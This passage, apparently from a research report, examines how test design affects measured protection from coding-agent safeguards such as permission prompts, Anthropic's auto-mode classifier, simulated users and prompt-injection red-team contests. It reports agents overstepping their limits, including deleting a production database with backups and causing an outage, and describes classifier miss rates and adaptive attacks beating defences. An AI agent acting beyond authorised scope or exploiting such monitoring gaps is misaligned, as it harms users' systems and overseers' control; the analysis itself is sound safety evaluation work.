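The testers had no stake in the code, which probably made them less careful than developers working on their own projects. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of their interviewees said they paid less attention there because they relied on the sandbox to contain any damage. A vendor's test environment is also controlled, so a tester who approved a destructive command may have judged, correctly, that it could not hurt anyone. Such approvals would have inflated the classifier's advantage.

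It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls them "paid developers". Testers who were not developers might not have recognised a destructive command even when they read it.

Knowing that they were being evaluated may have pushed the testers in the other direction. It is hard to say how far, because people who think their code is being judged may take more care over the code and less over the prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a "silent defect", an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers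 had shown them how their first solutions had actually performed. The increase gives some idea of how much an evaluation can affect people who know what it covers, though practice may explain part of it. Anthropic's testers knew only in general terms that they were being evaluated, which probably had a weaker effect.

The testers probably did better because the commands were clearly dangerous, which should make them easier to catch than the ambiguous ones that come up in ordinary work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). The clear danger probably raised the classifier's score as well, so its effect on the gap between the testers and the classifier is uncertain.

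Having nothing at stake cannot fully explain the 13.6%, because Yan's participants had nothing at stake either and blocked a share more than four times as large. Among those asked to approve every action, 65% refused to let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which was also outside the task but did little harm. The two studies measured different things, as Yan tested actions that went beyond the task, while the 13.6% refers to dangerous commands. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do.

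The two tests perhaps differed most in how often something went wrong. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found a little evidence that people stay more alert after a recent failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those figures come from 12 and 6 people respectively, and overall, participants did no better on defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Still, if rarity makes people careless, a test full of dangerous actions will make human review look more effective than it is. Anthropic's design avoids this problem better than Yan's.

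The tester study probably understates how well developers guard their own projects, but the error would have to be very large for developers to outperform the classifier. If they caught 60% of such commands, the classifier would still lead by 29 percentage points, down from 75. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he readily accepts that the classifier is better than constant human approval.

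### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Figures from real sessions come from users who, unlike test participants, have something at stake. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many are clicking reflexively. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

An approval rate doesn't measure how often users miss dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous command. Users who refused every dangerous command and about 2.5% of the harmless ones would approve 97% of prompts. Users who approved every dangerous command and refused about 3% of the harmless ones would also approve 97%. Anthropic would need to know which prompts were dangerous to tell these users apart.

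The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the difference between 39% and 3% is only weak evidence of how attentive users are.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 with manual approval and in auto mode, which uses the classifier. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged them for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged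 sessions in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Two equally safe modes could each have ten serious harms in 10,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more auto-mode sessions if they run longer and so have more chances to trigger a flag, or if the classifier's own blocks trigger flags. If it instead flags manual sessions more freely, the figures understate the advantage of auto mode.

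Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so its users had chosen it and may have differed from other users in experience or in the work they gave the agent. Many users have settings that approve commands in advance, so some commands in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt. If the grading model misses some of the same harms as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is.

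The gap between manual and auto mode was smaller in real sessions than the tester study suggests. Testers missed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, but serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in flagged manual sessions as in flagged auto-mode ones. If both modes produced and flagged dangerous commands equally often, and the classifier missed 11% of them as in the study, real users would be missing about 29%. The same ratio would result if users missed 86%, as the testers did, and the classifier missed 33% in real work. The study may have exaggerated the classifier's advantage, but the selection of sessions could also explain the smaller ratio.

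The two comparisons also score recoverable mistakes differently. The tester study counts a bad edit as a miss even if the developer would have found and reversed it an hour later, while the severity scale for real sessions gives such an edit a low score. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents interrupted or redirected agents and 73.9% reviewed their changes by hand, but neither check can make a password secret again once the agent has published it.

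Watching an agent closely also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people supervise a web agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Supervision helped the person and agent avoid manipulation together, but it also led people to focus on the agent's actions and overlook the page itself. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. The sample was small and the websites were static copies, so the study is evidence that these drawbacks exist but not a reliable measure of how large they are.

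### Whether experts notice more

Many practitioners believe they are careful. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access (full control of a computer). A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

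These answers come from unpaid volunteers whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Of the 115 respondents, the researchers asked the permission questions only to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were unsure whether they had. The other eight may have used tools that never asked, but they may also have been the least attentive people in the sample. For both reasons, the survey probably makes practitioners look more careful than they are.

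People's confidence is also a poor predictor of whether they catch errors. Participants in the programming study rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when someone has compromised their AI agent. On HAT-Lab, a platform the researchers built, 303 people each did three of nine realistic jobs with a compromised agent. In one job, participants chose a candidate from a set of CVs with an agent biased by a hidden instruction. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

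The rate of noticing was 8.6% among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 20% among those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25% among those who got an interrupting alert when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack.

The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of attacks. The paper reports the rate for a group of 183 people, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 encounters with an attack does. Elsewhere the paper gives the size of this group as 101, so its comparison of the three warnings needs some caution. The 8.6% also cannot be compared with the 13.6% from Anthropic's study, because HAT-Lab's attacks were meant to be hard to see and its participants reported what they had noticed instead of approving or refusing an action.

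Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants at noticing attacks. With only the disclaimer, they noticed 6.8%, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, experts noticed none of the attacks and the others noticed 8.1%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and trust how the agent works.

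HAT-Lab provides only weak evidence that expertise made people worse at noticing attacks. Across all three kinds of warning, experts noticed about 12% of attacks and non-experts about 15%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also steered people with coding experience towards the coding tasks, so the non-experts who did those tasks may have been fairly skilled. The study found no sign that expertise helped, either.

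In the programming study, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their rates are rough, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The two results are compatible because the tasks required different skills. Someone who reads code well can see that a function mishandles refunds, but that skill doesn't help much when the agent's answer looks sensible and the fault lies in a document it read. A permission prompt for a destructive shell command is closer to the programming task, since the approver has to know what the command does. Skilled developers would probably catch more of these commands than office workers, if they read the prompt. There is much less reason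 to expect a difference for prompts that describe an action in plain language, such as sending money to a stranger.

### Language models in the role of the user

Some tests of agents use simulated users instead of people. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning an order. The agent has to talk to this simulated customer, look up and change records, and follow the company's policies. A program compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Simulated users are cheap and let researchers repeat a test as often as they like, but they may be easier or harder to serve than real customers.

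Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in 77.8% with the simulator that gave the highest result of the 31 tested, a difference of about 14 points. The typical inflation was smaller, but most of the general-purpose models gave a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role, not to greater realism.

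The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give names and order numbers at once, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. An agent that does well with such a customer has had little practice drawing information out of a vague or impatient one.

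Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller overall gap on 18 retail tasks, using an older agent and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

This average combines larger errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the simulated success rate was 60%, the agent succeeded with 39% of people. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of people. Part of the second error is probably an artefact, because the researchers graded difficulty from only five runs per task. A task that the agent failed all five times by bad luck will look easier when it is retested, even with the same simulated user. On the full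 set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent's score also varied from 67% to 76% depending on which of four models played the customer.

The agent's success rate also varied by dialect. Among Americans, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. A company that tested its agent only on speakers of the standard dialect would overstate the agent's success with American customers as a whole, even if every tester were human.

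The people in these studies were also stand-ins. They played customers from a script and, like Anthropic's testers, lost nothing if the task went wrong. A participant who forgets part of the script causes a failure that a real customer, who knows what they want, might not. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They judged the user mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Role-playing may therefore have lowered the success rates with people, in which case simulated users inflate results less than the comparison suggests.

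The automatic score is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program had scored as failures, and only partly successful or unsuccessful in 33% of those it had scored as successes. The program cannot, for instance, distinguish an agent's correct refusal of a forbidden request from other outcomes. The 14-point inflation is therefore a difference in the benchmark's score, and the difference in the share of satisfied customers could be larger or smaller.

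Both studies measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether a safeguard works. No simulated customer had to approve or refuse a dangerous command, so the studies cannot show whether simulated users would make permission prompts look more or less effective. An agreeable simulator might approve everything and make the prompts look less effective, while a diligent one might read every command in full and make them look more effective. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to coding.

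Simulated approvers have a more basic problem, because a language model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead is doing the job of an action classifier. Researchers who used one in place of the user would be comparing two classifiers, and would learn little about people who have already clicked through 50 prompts. They could instruct the model to skim or tire, but making a simulator more human is not straightforward. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it behave more like their participants, some of its habits became more similar, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

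## Developers as test users and the effect of careless configuration

An action classifier compares each action with the user's request, so its test results depend more on what people ask for than on how watchful they are. The results also depend on settings, which determine whether an action reaches the classifier. A company that tests a classifier on its own engineers may be using requests and settings unlike those of its customers.

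### How auto mode decides

Anthropic divides the actions in Claude Code's auto mode into three tiers. The first tier runs without review and includes actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any action allowed by a rule the user has written, such as running a code formatter. The second tier is edits to files in the project folder. These also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, and these actions go to the action classifier.

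The classifier works in two stages. The first immediately allows or blocks each action and is instructed to block if in doubt. Anything it would block goes to the second stage, which reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and the output of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This leaves the classifier unable to check some facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

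The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting them in bulk. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or switching off logging. Users can edit these rules and list the servers and storage the classifier should trust. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in.

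### Tests on Anthropic's own employees

In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, also from employees' sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks, employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
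| Misses, employees' real overreach | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but lets more dangerous actions through.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", represents about nine of 52 actions. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for data leaks is narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those attempts for the test.

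The interval accounts only for chance, and the way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may also have made the classifier look better than it is. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which is probably also harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used its set of real overreach to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should receive. A design chosen because it does well on certain examples usually does a little worse on new ones.

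Anthropic's employees are also unlike many of its customers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In the roughly 70% of sessions where a model could infer the user's occupation, software jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, arts and media, management, and science. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the period, and operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%, so even a representative sample of actions would have gone out of date within months.

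The classifier's miss rate depends partly on how people word their requests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

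The direction of this bias is unclear. People who know little about a task tend to give less precise directions. The classifier might treat a vague request as permission, which would raise the miss rate, or it might block more actions because the user named nothing specific. Experts also hand over more work at a time. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each expert prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for each novice prompt, so an agent had more chances to go beyond an expert's request.

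The systems an agent can damage differ too. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes attempts to alter a production database and the upload of an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. A shop owner who maintains a website with Claude Code has no computing cluster, but may also have no backups and no colleagues to notice a mistake. The classifier could have the same miss rate for the shop owner as for Anthropic's engineers, but each miss could cause very different harm.

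Data from Gusto give some support to the false-block rate measured among Anthropic's employees. A typical session has about four prompts, each leading to around ten actions. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of those 40 actions, about 15% of sessions would contain a false block. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained any block, correct or not, so the false-block rate there was probably not much higher than among Anthropic's employees, unless Gusto's sessions were short or few of their actions reached the classifier.

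### Requests that leave out the limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and ran each in an isolated environment. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that held other jobs with similar names. For every request, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of them unauthorised.

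| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions that reached it. This false-block rate of 31.9% is about 80 times the rate for Anthropic's employees.

Ji and colleagues warn that their miss rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, whereas Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. They attribute the difference to the workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Neither figure reliably predicts the miss rate for ordinary users, whose requests are sometimes ambiguous, but presumably less often than those in a benchmark designed to be ambiguous.

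The test environment probably increased the number of misses from file edits. The projects kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in ordinary files, and when the agent could not find the usual command for removing an item, it edited the file directly. If the command had been easier to find, more removals would have gone to the classifier. But some real projects also control live systems through files in the project folder, and auto mode would miss the same kind of edit there.

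*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same 128 requests in November 2026. Of the unauthorised actions that reached each product's checker, Claude Code let through 54%, OpenAI's Codex 93% and Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%. These figures don't rank the checkers fairly, because each checker reviewed only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorised actions while Codex's proposed 84. None of the three checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

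Most of the misses came from missing information. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that made the action unauthorised was neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but this limit was not in the request.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to one named component. They gave each checker the same recorded actions with and without the statement.

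| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate of 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its checker does not always give the same result for the same action. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds. This variation is too small to explain the fall to 8%.

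Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one had no such effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more than before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. Stating the limits in the request also helped the agents themselves. None of the three proposed an unauthorised action when they repeated the 128 tasks this way.

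These results are the clearest evidence that the choice of test users could inflate a classifier's result. A developer who knows which jobs are shared can say so in a request, but someone new to the system can't. If test users usually stated the limits and ordinary users usually didn't, the miss rate could be several times higher in ordinary use. How often either group states them is unknown. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their statements of the limits from the answer key, so these were always correct and complete.

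Permission prompts may also have an advantage when these rules are missing. The person who made a request usually knows whose files they meant, and can refuse a deletion that a classifier has no grounds to block. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers worked on an invented project, so their results could not reflect such knowledge.

### What users switch off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those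 with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of active users had a rule this broad; otherwise, about 24% did.

25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Some of these users may not have been careless, since bypassing the checks is reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Others had grown tired of prompts. Gusto adopted auto mode because this fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

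Auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code at Anthropic, so tests on recent employee sessions would start from a configuration that many customers didn't have in June.

The makers of coding agents leave many protections for users to turn on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, looked for ten security features in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 instances, of which 109 were off by default. But 30 of the 205 were auto-approve modes, which remove protection, and 26 of those were off by default. Without them, 83 of 175 protections were off by default. Thirty of the 83 were read-only modes, which few people would want on all the time, so the makers' defaults are less careless than the count of 109 makes them look.

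*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to decide soundly (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

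The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with checks bypassed. This similarity does not show that bypassing the checks adds no risk, because the reports are good evidence of how damage happens but not of how often. Most were GitHub issues, which people usually file to get software fixed, and someone who had turned off the checks may have been less inclined to complain. The reports also cover 13 different agents, and 83 of them describe weaknesses without any demonstrated harm.

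Some users turned off a protection because it got in the way. One Cursor user disabled file-deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports also cast some doubt on auto mode's reason for not reviewing edits to project files. Among incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 17% involved a permanent partial loss, such as work not yet saved to version control.

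### Two agents with too much access

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage at the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that the agent caused the 13-hour outage after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro reportedly had the same access as a human operator, and Amazon did not require a second person to review its changes until after the incident.

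Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts, the agent had access that it should not have had without a further check. Even an accurate test of Kiro with properly limited access would not have revealed this failure.

In the second case, from April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes. It reportedly used an access token with much broader permissions than the task needed, and deleted backups along with the database.

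Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the hosting company, Railway, restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. A delay makes a missed deletion much less harmful, though it does not increase the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard catches.

### Coverage and catch rate

The effect of configuration on a safeguard's result follows from a simple formula:

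share of dangerous actions caught = coverage × catch rate

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the safeguard, and the catch rate is the share of those that it stops. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, 91 of 142 unauthorised actions reached the classifier, a coverage of 64%. The classifier stopped 27 of the 91, a catch rate of 30%, so it stopped 19% of all the unauthorised actions.

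For a rough estimate of ordinary use, suppose that the 25% of sessions that began with checks bypassed had no safeguard and that all the others ran in auto mode. If the classifier caught 83% of the dangerous actions that reached it, as in Anthropic's test on real overreach, it would catch 0.75 × 0.83, or about 62%, of all dangerous actions. A test in which every action reached the classifier would inflate that result by about 21 percentage points, to 83%, even though the classifier worked equally well in both cases.

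This estimate assumes that sessions in which people bypass the checks contain a quarter of all dangerous actions. If these sessions are longer or riskier than others and contain 40%, the share of dangerous actions caught falls to about 50%. If people mostly bypass the checks in disposable environments, and these sessions contain only 10%, the share caught rises to about 75%.

The estimate also assumes that nobody changes mode during a session and that every dangerous action in the other sessions reaches the classifier. If a tenth of those actions were edits to project files, coverage would fall to 67.5% and the share caught to 56%. Finally, the estimate assumes that the catch rate for employees applies to everyone. Sampling error in the 52 actions alone gives a range of 53% to 68% for the share caught.

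Configuration also lowers the protection from permission prompts. The paid testers saw a prompt for every dangerous command in the study and refused 13.6% of them. If prompts had appeared for only 75% of those commands, the testers would have caught about 10%, and fewer if they had written broad rules that let some of the commands run. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, so leaving such rules out of the study inflated the measured protection from prompts but not from the classifier.

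Coverage and catch rate can also affect each other. Suppose a strict classifier catches 95% of the dangerous actions that reach it but annoys so many users that coverage falls to 60%. It then stops 57% of all dangerous actions, while a more lenient classifier with a catch rate of 83% and coverage of 90% stops 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why a test with fixed settings could favour the wrong design.

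Yan's experiment with self-written permission rules is a real example of this interaction. The rule writers faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "ask" rules sent 199 back to them for approval, so the rules covered 94% of the actions. But the rule writers approved 67% of the 199, whereas people who decided on every action individually let through only 40%.

Part of this difference could be a selection effect, since cautious people may have blocked some actions with "never" rules, leaving fewer to refuse. But even if those blocks count as refusals, the rule writers stopped only 42% of the actions covered by a block or a prompt, compared with 60% in the other group. They may have felt their rules had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the rule writers later than the others, so the groups may have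 differed from the start.

Even a decisive rule works only if the system applies it to the right actions. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### What a new default changes

A new default can raise coverage even if users are no more careful than before. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If a user had allowed every Python program in advance and had never chosen a permission mode, the classifier would now review those programs without the user editing the rule. The June figures therefore no longer describe these users well.

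The change does less for people who bypass the checks. Users who had already chosen a different default might see one offer to switch, and nothing changed for those who had fixed their default. If half of the bypassed sessions moved to auto mode, coverage in the earlier estimate would rise from 75% to 87.5%, and the share caught from 62% to 73%. Company administrators can go further and set the default for everyone. Garner Health did this for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands.

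Auto mode also reduces coverage of file edits. With manual approval, Claude Code normally asks before it modifies a file, but in auto mode it edits project files without asking or consulting the classifier. This removes a real check for users who read every edit, though little protection for those who approved every edit without reading it. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. When the company changed the default in August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

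## Red teams as stand-ins for hostile environments

Prompt injection involves an attacker whom neither the user nor the software company has chosen. To test how well an agent and its safeguards resist such attacks, companies employ red teams to play the attacker, then report the share of attacks that succeeded. Readers can easily mistake that share for a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed, which the red team did not measure.

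### What a red-team result could mean

A red team's success rate could be read as the rate of harm in ordinary use, meaning the share of tasks in which an agent does damage, whether or not anyone attacked it. It could also be read as the success rate of a typical attacker, who might hide a line of text on a web page and hope that an agent reads and obeys it. A determined attacker, who studies a target, tries many times and changes tactics after each failure, has a different success rate.

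Let a be the share of tasks in which an agent meets an attack, s the share of those attacks that succeed, and e the share of all other tasks in which the agent does damage without an attacker's help. Then

harm in ordinary use = a × s + (1 − a) × e

Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and the agent does damage by mistake in one in 10,000 of the other tasks. Harm then occurs in about 1.05 tasks per 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from mistakes. Treating a red team's 5% success rate as the rate of harm in ordinary use would overstate that harm almost 500 times. But the 5% would understate the threat from a determined attacker, who would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

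A public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, shows that an AI agent can resist almost every attack and still fail in many scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to turn agents against their users by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 models tested. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but together the contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

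The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-turn attack because contestants, unlike most real attackers, could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the scoring may have lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but left a clue in its reply. Users may well overlook such a clue, since few of HAT-Lab's participants noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent. The rates also average all attempts, including those by beginners and experts' first drafts, so the best contestants could succeed more often than the rates suggest.

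### Who attacks, and on what terms

Prizes attract people who think they can win them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which people attacked anonymous agents that ran on 22 models and used simulated tools. According to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan shared prizes from a $171,800 pool among 161 participants, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews. Participants could win prizes for finding many successful attacks and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. A criminal has different incentives, because one successful attack on a valuable target may be enough.

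A few people can determine the result of a red-teaming contest. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest with $40,000 in prizes and found that the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The researchers also found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with almost no rewording. Four of these families each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have concluded that attacks were much harder to reuse.

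The three-week time limit also matters, because successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. With more time, they would probably have broken more scenarios, at about the same success rate per attempt.

The organisers also decide what the attackers may attack. Contestants could plant text in only one place, and the agent then had a single turn to respond. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters on model inputs and outputs, so the contest tested the models without some of the protection users normally have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week contest that targets production agent software, which should better show how complete products perform.

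Finally, testers can let attackers adapt to the defence or can fix the attacks in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, but adapted attacks succeeded against those two more than 95% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar case for holding contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, arguing that real adversaries keep tailoring their techniques to particular targets and that a fixed list of attacks cannot.

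A typical attacker would not achieve these high success rates. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether enough effort could break a defence.

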